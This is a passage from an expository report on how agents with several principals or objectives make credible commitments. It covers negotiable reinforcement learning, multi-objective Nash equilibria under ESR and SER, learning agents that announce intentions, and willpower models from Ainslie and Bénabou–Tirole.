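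Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some pair of starting weights and evaluates each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. The weights change by the same calculation as Bayes' rule, which shifts a forecaster's confidence towards the hypothesis that predicted the data better. Here, the party that forecasts better gains influence over the robot's aims as well as its predictions. If the parties agree about the facts, their weights never change and the policy maximises Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

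The robot's plan is dynamically consistent even though its weights change. Before seeing the cake, it plans to give everything to Alice if the cake is red, and it does so. The procrastinator has constant weights but keeps abandoning its plans. An agent's reliability therefore depends on whether its weights change in the way its original plan requires, not on whether they change at all.

### Agreement in advance

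According to Critch, the parties must accept these shifts or miss an improvement that both want, because a policy isn't Pareto optimal as long as some further bet would appeal to both of them. The shifts are thus part of the agreement, and neither party can later complain that the robot changed its priorities without permission.

It is less clear whether the bet is a good one. Whatever the true probability of red, Alice and Bob's expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet, compared with 40 if they share. The bet is a gain only according to their own forecasts, which can't both be right. Pitis makes the related point that such a policy is socially suboptimal if the agent has better information than the people it serves, and suggests trying to reconcile their beliefs first. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) doubted that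 human principals would want such a policy at all, because people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side.

The theorem also requires each party to know the other's beliefs and still not revise its own. Critch calls this assumption critical and admits it is unrealistic when one party knows that the other has seen additional evidence. The party with less information might then give up some of its weight in exchange for what the other knows.

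The rule can also reward a party for misreporting its beliefs, although another reviewer hoped it would discourage cheating, since each party benefits from a model that explains the observations well. In the cake example, suppose Bob claims to think that red and green are equally likely, and the starting weights stay equal. A green cake still gives him everything, because the ratio is 0.5 to 0.1 in his favour. But a red cake now gives Alice only 0.9/1.4, or about 64 per cent of the weight, which is below 2/3, so the robot splits it. By his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 instead of 27. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than she would get from always sharing. Critch lists this kind of misreporting among the problems that his framework doesn't solve.

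### A robot that turns around

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule on a robot in a simulated grid of ice. One principal wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of failing, which makes the robot slip to a neighbouring square.

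In the first run, every move succeeded. The robot set off towards goal 2, but each successful step counted in favour of the first principal, who had given it a probability of 1, while the second had given it 0.8. Eight successes multiply the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by (1/0.8)⁸, or about 6. At the ninth frame, the robot turned towards goal 1. In the second run, the world was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

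They also ran 100 simulations from every position to estimate how each losing principal would have judged its prospects along the way. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then dropped sharply. The experiment is small, as the reviewers pointed out, with two runs in a simple world. But it shows how long a losing party may remain satisfied with an agreement that is slowly turning against it.

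The agreement is also most likely to break down once its bets are settled. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the losing principals may be tempted to stop cooperating, and Critch and Russell note that the principals have to remain willing to honour the contract at that point. Their theorem describes a policy that the robot follows to the end, and it doesn't model principals who can still switch the robot off.

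### What an outsider can't foresee

A non-owner who deals with the robot has a different problem. Suppose one owner of the delivery van cares only about speed and the other only about safety, with starting weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In the trust game, driving slowly scored 2 for speed and 0 for safety, while speeding scored 7 and −5. With these weights, driving slowly is worth 0.8 and speeding −0.2. The van promises a shop that it will drive slowly.

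The owners also disagree about the weather. The owner who cares about speed gives each morning a 0.9 probability of being dry, and the other owner gives it 0.1. If the first morning is dry, the weights become 0.36 and 0.06, a ratio of 6 to 1. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, driving slowly is worth about 1.7 and speeding about 5.3, so the van speeds. The weather matters only because the owners disagreed about it, since it has no effect on either owner's payoff from the trip.

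The owners see the van as having kept a conditional agreement to drive slowly unless the mornings turned out dry, but the shop heard an unconditional promise and sees a breach. Knowing the starting weights would not have helped the shop predict the change, because those weights favored slow driving. If the owners' forecasts had been reversed, the same dry morning would have made the van more cautious.

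The shop can't predict the van's speed from that morning's weather either, because the weights depend on the entire record. After one dry and one rainy morning, the ratio is back where it started and the van drives slowly. After two dry mornings and one rainy one, the ratio is 6 to 1 again and the van speeds in the rain. If the shop knew both forecasts and the weather so far, it could predict every trip. Without the forecasts, it would have to infer the pattern from many trips, and on some of them it would lose a parcel.

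None of the papers on negotiable reinforcement learning measures how outsiders respond to such an agent, so this conclusion is an inference from the theorem. It applies most directly to agents with several principals. An engineer whose speed and safety subsystems forecast the weather differently has no reason to make their weights depend on which one predicts better, because she can combine their data into one forecast for both to use.

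## Games in which each player has several objectives

The shop that trusted the delivery van with a parcel had only one aim. Often the other party has several objectives too, and each side has to predict how the other will trade off its objectives. Game theorists start by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the players agree on an equilibrium, nobody needs to enforce the agreement, because a player who expects the others to follow it can't gain by breaking it.

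John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game with single-number payoffs has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. That guarantee can fail when players have several objectives and combine them non-linearly.

### Payoffs with several parts

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe two commuters who travel between the same two places. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and a train ticket costs 5 for a journey of 30 minutes. If both take the taxi, they split the fare:

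| | Second takes taxi | Second takes train |
|---|---|---|
| First takes taxi | Each pays 10 and travels 10 minutes | First: 20 and 10 minutes; second: 5 and 30 minutes |
| First takes train | First: 5 and 30 minutes; second: 20 and 10 minutes | Each pays 5 and travels 30 minutes |

Each payoff is a vector with one entry per objective. Each player scalarises this vector, or reduces it to a single number, with a utility function. Suppose a commuter cares about money and time, and counts each minute as a cost of 0.5. A shared taxi then costs her 15 in total, the train 20 and a taxi alone 25, so she will keep a promise to take the taxi only if she expects someone to share it. A commuter who counts each minute as a cost of 1 will take the taxi even alone, because it costs him 30 and the train costs 35.

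Each commuter can look up the fares and the timetable but not the other's utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that agents may deliberately hide their utility functions, since a rival could exploit them.

### Scoring each outcome or scoring the average

When outcomes vary, a player can apply the utility function at two different points. *Expected scalarised returns*, or ESR, means scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores. *Scalarised expected returns*, or SER, means averaging the outcomes and then scoring the average. For a payoff vector **p** and a utility function u, the formulas are

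$$\text{ESR}=E[u(\mathbf{p})]\qquad\qquad \text{SER}=u(E[\mathbf{p}])$$

Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, give the example of a commuter who values speed and comfort equally and multiplies the two scores. The scores are (0, 2) one day and (2, 0) the next. The product is 0 on both days, so the expected scalarised return (ESR) is 0. The average scores are (1, 1), and their product is 1, so the scalarised expected return (SER) is 1.

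Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* that the two methods agree if the utility function is a weighted sum. Nash's guarantee of an equilibrium therefore still holds for players with fixed weights, however many objectives they have.

The right method depends on what the user cares about. ESR, which scores each possible result, suits a patient who will have a treatment once. SER suits a user who cares about the average result of a policy that the agent carries out many times. But a repeated policy can still call for ESR. In an example from Rădulescu and colleagues, a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least 75 per cent of the time should use SER, while one who commutes just as often but can't be late on any day should use ESR.

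Players in the same game may differ in whether they score each outcome separately or score their average outcome. Röpke and colleagues imagine a small gym shared by an occasional visitor and an athlete. The visitor scores each workout separately and always runs. The athlete averages her gains in fitness and strength across sessions, then multiplies the two averages. Her gains are (4, 1) when she runs and (1, 4) when she lifts weights, so doing only one of them scores 4. Alternating gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), which scores 6.25. An analyst who scored her sessions one at a time would get 4 for each and wrongly conclude that running every day is just as good as alternating.

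### A game without an equilibrium

Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, use a game with two players, called row and column after their places in the table. Both receive the same payoff vector:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Row plays R | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

The game is like two purchasing agents each ordering two crates a day for the same shop, where L is coffee and R is tea. Row wants the shop to specialise, so its utility is the sum of the squares, p₁² + p₂². Column wants a balanced stock, so its utility is the product, p₁p₂.

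Suppose both players score averages. If row plays L with probability a and column with probability b, the average stock is 2a + 2b crates of coffee and 4 − 2a − 2b of tea. Writing d for a + b − 1, which is zero when the stock is balanced, the utilities are

$$u_{\text{row}}=8+8d^2\qquad\qquad u_{\text{column}}=4-4d^2$$

Column can always restore balance by setting b to 1 − a. If row orders coffee 70 per cent of the time, for example, column orders it 30 per cent of the time. But if column stays at 1 − a and row switches from a to a different probability a′, row gets 8 + 8(a′ − a)², which is more than the 8 it gets when the average is balanced. Column therefore wants to change its strategy whenever the average is unbalanced, and row wants to whenever it is balanced, so the game has no equilibrium even though the players may randomise.

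Rădulescu and colleagues first proved that equilibria may be missing in this way. Their proof used a version of the game with a third action, which amounts to ordering one crate of each.

If both players score each day separately, a day when they match is worth 16 to row and 0 to column, and a day when they differ is worth 8 to row and 4 to column. The game then has ordinary single-number payoffs, so it has an equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. They match half the time, so row averages 12 and column averages 2. Neither can gain by choosing differently, because coffee and tea are equally good when the other player is tossing a fair coin.

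The players' interests are equally opposed under both methods. The stock always adds up to four crates, so row's utility plus twice column's is always 16. The methods differ in the value they give to randomising. Under ESR, a coin toss between two actions is worth the average of the two. Under SER, if row tosses a coin, column gets 3 by always ordering coffee or always ordering tea, but 4 by mixing them evenly. Column strictly prefers the mixture to either action alone, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Row, by contrast, gets less by mixing.

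Because the game has no equilibrium, at least one player will have a reason to break its commitment, whatever plans the two announce. A contract that enforces a joint plan also cannot make both players better off than another plan would, because any gain for one player is a loss for the other.

### The cost of going first

A leader commits to a strategy first, and a follower sees the commitment and responds. The values below were calculated from the game for this report and do not come from the papers. They assume that the follower knows the leader's probabilities and responds with its best strategy.

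Under SER, if row leads with any probability a, column answers with 1 − a. The average is (2, 2), so row gets 8 and column gets 4. If column leads with probability b, row answers by always ordering whichever product column orders more often, so the imbalance d is the larger of b and 1 − b. Column minimizes d by choosing b = 1/2. The average is then (3, 1) or (1, 3), so row gets 10 and column gets 3.

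Under ESR, when the row player leads, it does best by committing to a fair coin flip between its actions. Column's reply then makes no difference, and row gets 12. When the column player leads, it also does best by committing to a fair coin flip, and row again gets 12.

| | Row leads | Column leads | Equilibrium without a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's value, scoring averages (SER) | 8 | 10 | None |
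| Column's value, scoring averages (SER) | 4 | 3 | None |
| Row's value, scoring each outcome (ESR) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Column's value, scoring each outcome (ESR) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under SER, both players would rather follow than lead, because each gains when the other is bound. An outsider should therefore expect neither to volunteer a binding promise. In Schelling's example, by contrast, a house buyer gained by binding himself in view of the seller.

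An unenforced announcement would not be credible either. If row announces that it will always order coffee, column orders tea, and row could then raise its utility from 8 to 16 by switching to tea as well. A fine would have to exceed 8 to prevent this. If row announces a fair coin instead, it could gain only 2 by deviating, so a smaller fine is enough. But one order of tea would prove that row had broken a promise to order only coffee, while the promise of a fair coin is much harder to check because no single order can prove that the coin was unfair.

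When an owner scores averages, past results can also give a player a reason to break a promise. Suppose an owner judges column on the actual average over two days, and column has promised to order the opposite of whatever row announces. On the first day a mix-up leaves the shop with (4, 0). On the second, row announces tea. If column keeps its promise, the two-day average is (3, 1), worth 3. If it orders tea too, the average is (2, 2), worth 4. An owner who scored each day separately would give column 4 for keeping the promise on the second day and 0 for breaking it. This is an inference from the utility function, since SER itself concerns expected averages. But owners who judge agents on monthly averages will see only a finite record.

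### Leaders with a single objective

Leading is safer when each player's payoff is a single number. Röpke and colleagues cite a theorem by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that a leader in a two-player game does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. The basic reason is that the leader can announce its own part of the equilibrium. The follower's part is still a best reply, so the leader gets its equilibrium payoff if the follower plays it. Another announcement may give the leader a higher payoff.

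Here is a standard kind of example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays In | Follower plays Out |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader always gets 1 more from Up than from Down. Without commitment, the leader therefore plays Up, the follower plays In, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Out and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to choosing between Up and Down by a fair coin flip, the follower is indifferent between In and Out, and the leader gets 3.5 on average if the follower plays Out but only 1.5 if the follower plays In.

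*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this weakness is typical. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is unique with probability 1. It is either a single action or a mixture to which the follower has another, equally good reply that hurts the leader. The leader can protect itself by adjusting the mixture. If it plays Up 49 per cent of the time, the follower strictly prefers Out, and the leader gets 3.49. But the follower gets only slightly more from Out (0.51) than from In (0.49), so a slightly careless follower may still choose In and leave the leader with 1.49.

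This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The coffee-and-tea game under ESR is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so row can guarantee 12 by committing to a fair coin, no matter how column breaks the tie.

The reasoning behind von Stengel and Zamir's theorem also works under SER whenever an equilibrium exists. The coffee-and-tea game has no equilibrium for the leader to announce, so the theorem gives the leader no guarantee. Players with a single objective may also prefer to follow. For example, a firm that competes on price may want its rival to announce a price first. The coffee-and-tea game is unusual because the order of moves matters even though the players' interests are exactly opposed. In finite games with single-number payoffs, John von Neumann's minimax theorem rules this out as long as players can randomise.

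Leading can still pay under SER. Another of the games that Röpke and colleagues use has the same utility functions but different payoffs:

| | Column plays L | Column plays M |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| Row plays M | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

If row commits to L, column's best reply is L, giving row 17 and column 4. If column commits to M, row's best reply is M, giving row 13 and column 6. Each player therefore prefers committing to responding. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the player that commits has no incentive to deviate afterwards.

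### Preferences that guarantee an equilibrium

Röpke and colleagues prove that a game scored by averages has an equilibrium if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a blend of two payoff vectors is never worse than the worse of the two:

$$u(\lambda\mathbf{x}+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{y})\;\ge\;\min\{u(\mathbf{x}),u(\mathbf{y})\}\qquad\text{for all }\lambda\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

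Players who like a balance between objectives have such preferences. Column's product qualifies as long as payoffs aren't negative. Row's sum of squares doesn't, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 to row, while their midpoint, (2, 2), is worth 8.

The proof treats each mixed strategy as a single action in a larger game with a continuous range of actions. As a player shifts probability from one strategy to another, its average payoff vector moves along a straight line, so its utility is still quasiconcave in its own strategy. An older theorem guarantees that continuous games of this kind have an equilibrium.

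If row instead cared only about coffee, it would order coffee every day, column would order tea, and neither would want to change. Row would also be willing to announce its plan, because column's reply could not make row regret it.

Any increasing function of a single number is quasiconcave, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium under SER when each player has one objective and a continuous, increasing utility function. With two objectives, the guarantee can fail even when both players' utility functions increase with each objective, as in the coffee-and-tea game. This is a rare case in which adding a second objective removes a guarantee that supports credible commitment. The guarantee still holds for any number of objectives if the players use fixed weights or prefer balance.

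The theorem doesn't cover some common preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues describe utility functions with a threshold, which give 0 unless one objective reaches a minimum. A safety requirement could take this form. These functions are discontinuous at the threshold, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, though one may exist.

Similar tastes don't guarantee an equilibrium either. Röpke and colleagues construct a two-action game in which both players value the sum of their squared payoffs across objectives. Neither gains by randomising, because averaging different payoff vectors lowers its utility. But for every pair of fixed actions, one player would gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

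### Equilibria that depend on the scoring method

Even if both scoring methods have equilibria, they may not be the same ones. Röpke and colleagues show this with a game in which both players get (1, 0) if they both play A, (0, 1) if they differ, and (−10, 0) if they both play B. Each player's utility is

$$u(p_1,p_2)=0.1\,p_1+\max(0,p_1)\cdot\max(0,p_2)$$

Under ESR, the only equilibrium is for both players to play A, which gives each 0.1. Under SER, one player can do better by playing A only 55 per cent of the time while the other always plays A. The average payoff is then (0.55, 0.45), which is worth 0.3025 to each player, and neither gains by changing strategy. Someone who scored each outcome separately, as under ESR, would therefore expect both players to keep a promise to play A, but under SER one of them would break it and both would benefit.

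SER and ESR are easier to reconcile when players don't randomise. Röpke and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in fixed actions under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR. The reverse holds if every player's utility is quasiconvex, meaning that a blend of two outcomes is never better than the better of the two. In that case, an analyst can find all the equilibria in fixed actions by scoring each cell of the table first. Adding objectives lengthens only the scoring step, so a game with ten objectives is about as hard to analyse as one with two.

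### Hidden plans and private recommendations

A game with no equilibrium in mixed strategies can have one if players may use a wider range of strategies. In *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023) let a player choose at random among mixed strategies, which they call a hierarchical strategy. The player applies their utility function to the average payoff of each mixed strategy, then averages the resulting utilities. If the utility functions are continuous, an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies always exists.

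In the coffee-and-tea game, row can toss one coin at the start and then order the same product every day. Column doesn't know which product row will order, so its best plan is to order both equally often. By direct calculation, row gets 10 and column gets 3, and neither can gain by changing its strategy. Row could even announce this method, as long as it kept the result of the toss secret. Row gets 2 more this way than by announcing its daily probabilities.

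In a shop, though, column would soon learn the secret. After a week of coffee, it would start ordering tea, and the average would move back towards balance. The equilibrium is stable only if column chooses its plan once or can't see what row orders, but many of the situations that SER fits best involve repeated dealings in which players can learn.

Rădulescu and colleagues also consider a mediator that privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. In the coffee-and-tea game, the mediator picks one of the four pairs of actions, each with equal probability, and keeps recommending it. Each player expects the other to be equally likely to order either product, so following the recommendation is worth 10 to row and 3 to column, the same as switching to the other product.

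However, the definition compares the recommended action only with other single actions. If column ignored the device and tossed a coin every day, it would expect an average of (2, 2), which is worth 4. Varying the recommendations from day to day doesn't help. The average over all of them is (2, 2), so row gains by ignoring them and always ordering the same product.

### Letting players announce their intentions

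Röpke and colleagues tested whether announcements help learning agents that score averages. They used five games, each with two objectives and the same two utility functions. Two of the games have no equilibrium and three have at least one in fixed actions. Each experiment ran for 5,000 plays, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 trials. In every protocol the players took turns to lead:

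- *Cooperative action communication*: the leader announces its next action, and the follower adjusts its strategy before playing. Each player has to use the same strategy for leading and following, which limits how far it can exploit the other.
- *Self-interested action communication*: the leader again announces an action, but each player learns one strategy for leading and a separate reply to every possible announcement.
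- *Cooperative policy communication*: the leader announces its probabilities instead of its next action.
- *Hierarchical communication*: the leader also learns whether to announce anything, with one of the other three protocols available when it does.

Without communication, the agents usually reached an equilibrium if there was one. In the two games without one, their average utilities settled but their strategies kept changing, because each player's adjustment gave the other a reason to respond. The pairs of actions they played most often yielded (2, 2), the column player's ideal. Someone who relied on what an agent would do on a particular day could not have learned it from the averages.

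Röpke and colleagues infer from steeper learning curves that both cooperative protocols moderately sped up learning in games with an equilibrium. In games without one, the agents strayed less from the balanced outcome during learning. Announcing an action also helped the agents find row's preferred equilibrium, worth 17 and 4, more often than without communication. Announcing probabilities did not, perhaps because it gave the follower less precise information. Even with announced actions, the agents reached column's preferred equilibrium more often than row's. The researchers suggest that unbalanced payoffs are harder to learn because their advantage appears only once an agent has estimated them well.

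In the coffee-and-tea game, the self-interested agents behaved differently from the ideal followers in the arithmetic above, against whom a column leader could get only 3. In the experiment, row learned a separate reply to each announcement, and the best reply to either one by itself is to match it. So if column announces coffee and tea equally often, row's matching orders bring the average back to (2, 2), and column gets 4. Row could have had 10 by always ordering coffee. How much column can get as leader therefore depends on whether row scores its replies one at a time or all together.

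In some experiments, the players could choose whether to communicate under the self-interested protocol. In longer runs of the games without an equilibrium, the row player ended up communicating in about 80 per cent of its turns as leader, and the column player in about 20 per cent. Röpke and colleagues think the likely cause is that the row player profited early on from the column player's imperfect replies. The column player already got its best result without announcing anything, so an announcement could only put that result at risk.

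These experiments show how announcements affect learning, but they don't measure credibility, because the protocols force a leader to play the action it has announced. The games are also small, with two or three actions per player, and their payoffs have no noise. All have two objectives, so the results don't show what happens with more.

### Taking turns

In the two games with several equilibria, the self-interested agents often learned to alternate. The leader announced an action from its preferred equilibrium, the other agent went along with it, and they swapped roles at the next play. A repeating sequence of strategies is a *cyclic Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by switching to a different sequence. Röpke and colleagues believe they were the first to observe such equilibria in games with vector payoffs.

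Players who score their average payoffs can gain by alternating between actions. In an example from the paper, both players get (10, 2) if they both play A, (2, 10) if they both play B, and (0, 0) otherwise, and each player's score is the product of its two average payoffs. If both always play A, each scores 10 × 2 = 20. If they alternate between A and B together, the average is (6, 6) and each scores 36. They need to coordinate, because if each tossed its own fair coin, the average would be only (3, 3), for a score of 9.

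In the experimental game, one equilibrium is worth 17 to the row player and 4 to the column player, and the other is worth 13 and 6. Alternating between them gives an average payoff of (3.5, 1.5), which is worth 14.5 to the row player and 5.25 to the column player under their utility functions. Each does better than if the other's preferred equilibrium were played every time. Röpke and colleagues confirm that this cycle is an equilibrium, although they note that taking turns at leading doesn't always produce one.

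An agent in such a cycle may look unreliable to someone who sees only part of it. A supplier who watches the agent play L on Monday and M on Tuesday might conclude that its priorities have changed, when it is following an arrangement it has no reason to abandon. The supplier needs to know which objective's turn it is to lead to predict the agent's next action.

With the hierarchical protocol, some pairs of agents used silence as the signal. One agent always made an announcement when it led and played one equilibrium, while the other led without announcing and played the second equilibrium. In other trials, the agents stuck with whichever protocol had worked well early on, so the same design could produce either a cycle or a constant strategy.

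### Regulators as leaders

Governments often have to move first, because they commit themselves by publishing laws. Röpke and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Ankur Sinha, Pekka Malo and colleagues of a regulator and a mining company. The regulator wants both less pollution and more tax revenue, and the company responds to the rules the regulator sets.

Whether a regulator of this kind should worry about going first depends on its preferences. The existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any version of the game with finitely many actions if the regulator scores average results and prefers a balance between clean water and revenue, and the company cares only about average profit. The regulator can then announce its part of an equilibrium and expect at least its equilibrium payoff, provided that the company breaks any ties in the regulator's favour. A regulator that would rather have either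 very clean water or very high revenue than a moderate amount of both has no such assurance.

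## Promises between an agent's own parts

The players in the previous games were separate agents, but the same kind of game can describe one agent whose earlier and later selves want different things. As Fontaine (2024) recounts, Schelling moved from studying commitment in international conflict to studying self-control.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou gives the example of saving for retirement. Today's self wants a comfortable old age but would rather leave the saving to later selves, since one deposit makes little difference to that goal whether or not they save. Every self reasons this way, so none of them saves, although they would all prefer that each saved a little. Andreou calls this an intrapersonal Prisoner's Dilemma.

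### Permanent punishment between two subsystems

Subsystems that act side by side can face the same dilemma. Suppose the delivery van's speed subsystem picks the route and its safety subsystem sets the length of the daily inspection. Each can yield to the other's objective or insist on its own, with these invented payoffs (speed's first):

| | Safety yields | Safety insists |
|---|---|---|
| Speed yields | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
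| Speed insists | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

On any single day, insisting pays more whatever the other subsystem does. But the two meet every day, so each can follow a rule of permanent punishment: yield until the other first insists, then insist forever. Let T = 5 be the payoff for insisting while the other yields, R = 3 the payoff when both yield, and P = 1 the payoff when both insist. Yielding every day is at least as good as breaking the arrangement if

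$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;T+\frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5$$

A bigger temptation raises the threshold. If T were 9, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75.

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Both subsystems insisting every day is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a subsystem that yields alone gets 0 instead of 1. Repeated games often have many equilibria. In the version of the folk theorem that *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) restates, a patient player facing short-lived opponents can get any payoff within a range.

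### When control changes hands

Now suppose that a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 has been choosing the routes, and that a planner with a discount factor of 0.4 takes over. The objective and the daily payoffs stay the same, but the two planners value the arrangement differently:

| Discount factor | Yield every day | Insist today, both insist afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |

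The new planner breaks the arrangement on its first day. If both subsystems know the handover date, cooperation fails earlier. On the day before the handover, the old planner expects cooperation to end tomorrow whatever it does, so it can gain 2 by insisting today. The safety subsystem can reason the same way, so neither has a reason to cooperate the day before that, or on any earlier day.

An uncertain handover date does less damage than a known one. Suppose the impatient planner has a probability h of taking over each night, and that both subsystems will notice and insist from then on. The patient planner's discount factor is then effectively 0.9(1 − h), which stays above 0.5 as long as h is below 4/9. The van's subsystems could therefore still cooperate today with a 40 per cent chance of a handover every night.

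Control can also pass between different selves of an agent's owner. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage describes a finance chief who tells an AI agent to flag any contract renewal above 5 per cent, then at 11 p.m. orders it to push one through. Schrage proposes that the agent log the conflict instead of complying or refusing. The paper is conceptual and has no formal model.

### Ainslie's account of willpower

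The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves. Each self wants whatever looks most valuable at that moment and can see what earlier selves did. It either takes a small reward now or waits for a larger one.

Ainslie's account depends on hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that Jackson and Yariv derived for large groups. A person who divides the value of a reward D days away by 1 + D takes 10 now over 18 tomorrow, because the 18 is worth only 9 today. Two days earlier, the same options were worth about 3.3 and 4.5, so the person planned to wait for the 18.

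Now suppose the person expects to face this choice today, in two days and in four days, and to decide the same way each time. Always taking the smaller reward is worth 10 + 3.3 + 2 = 15.3, and always waiting is worth 9 + 4.5 + 3 = 16.5, so waiting is better, even today. With a constant discount factor, grouping the choices would not change which option is better, because both values in each later pair would shrink by the same proportion.

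Nothing forces a person's later selves to keep an earlier promise. Only prediction links them. Someone who has resisted temptation before expects to resist again, and giving in today would weaken that expectation. Ainslie thinks direct precommitment has limited use in everyday life, although even pigeons and rats can learn to use devices that prevent their preferences from changing later.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that tested whether people are more willing to wait for a larger reward when they see today's choice as a predictor of later ones. The participants preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both payments were moved ten days later. The experimenters then told them that the same choice would come up four more times and that they could decide differently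 each time. A third switched to the larger, later sum. Suggesting that today's choice was the best guide to the later ones raised this to 46 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent chose to wait. Seeing today's choice as a predictor therefore had an effect, but a much smaller one than an imposed rule.

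### Self-reputation

Bénabou and Tirole explain why giving in today would make giving in tomorrow more likely. In their model, people don't know how strong their willpower is and learn about it from what they have done. A lapse therefore changes what they believe about themselves, and later selves can't undo that by agreement. Bénabou and Tirole don't rely on permanent punishment because it allows infinitely many equilibria and because the selves could renegotiate after a lapse, since they would all do better by starting afresh.

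The model has two days. Each morning, the person takes an easy option or attempts a task. A person who attempts the task must decide in the afternoon whether to persevere. The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions:

- The easy option is worth 4, but in the morning it feels like 8.
- Attempting the task and giving up brings 6 later.
- Persevering brings 15 later at a cost of 5. In the afternoon, this cost feels like 6.25 to a strong-willed person and 10 to a weak-willed one.

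People discover their type from the afternoon's craving, but by the next morning they can't recall how strong it was. They can remember only what they did, and if they lapsed, they remember it with probability λ.

On the second afternoon, the choice can't affect any later period, so a strong-willed person perseveres, because 15 − 6.25 is more than 6, and a weak-willed person gives up, because 15 − 10 is less than 6. That morning, a person who believes they are strong-willed with probability ρ values the attempt at 10ρ + 6(1 − ρ), which exceeds 8 only if ρ is above one half.

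A weak-willed person would lose 1 by persevering on the first afternoon. But if the next morning's self remembers a lapse, it will know its will is weak and take the easy option, worth 4, instead of making an attempt worth 6. Someone whose initial ρ is above one half therefore perseveres if 2γλ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9, λ has to be above about 0.56, so people who easily forget their lapses have too little reason to resist.

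People who are less confident in their willpower resist temptation less often. Suppose ρ, the probability they assign to being strong-willed, starts at 0.25, and they remember every lapse. If weak-willed people always persevered, a clean record would not be evidence of strong will, and ρ would stay too low for a second attempt. In equilibrium, weak-willed people persevere one time in three, so a clean record raises ρ to one half, which is just enough for a second attempt.

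The model also predicts that external control can hinder self-control later. Someone forced to persevere on the first day learns nothing about their own will, and if ρ started below one half, they won't try on the second day. When people can't tell good excuses from bad ones, concern for self-reputation may also lead them to follow harmful rules rigidly, because any exception would look like weakness.

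Applying this model to an artificial agent takes some inference. A planner that can look up its own discount factor learns nothing about its patience from its past choices, so it has no self-reputation to protect. The model fits better if the agent's priorities are encoded in a trained network and it cannot look them up. Complete logs would then put λ close to 1, which favours restraint.

### A day self and a night self

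*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an online essay by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), written under Ngo's mentorship, describes a repeated game between a day self and a night self. In the model, the day self makes commitments, and the night self has an incentive to honour them because repetition lets it build a reputation.

This resembles the repeated trust game, except that the day self takes the shop's role and the night self takes the van's. With the same payoffs, the night self keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least one half.

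The essay points out that the model keeps the same two selves in every round, although each round stands for a different day. If tonight's self exists only tonight, any punishment will fall on its successors, and the discount factor has to represent how much tonight's self cares about them. Assuming that the same selves persist is more natural for software, where the same program can run every night until an update replaces it.

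### How distrust sustains itself

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* uses Dean, who wants to be hard-working, to illustrate the problem. He would work better after an early night, but he stays up because he doesn't trust tomorrow's self to use the rest well. Charlie keeps the same late hours because she would feel guilty about stopping after a lax day. Only Dean's problem is distrust, although an observer would see the same habits in both.

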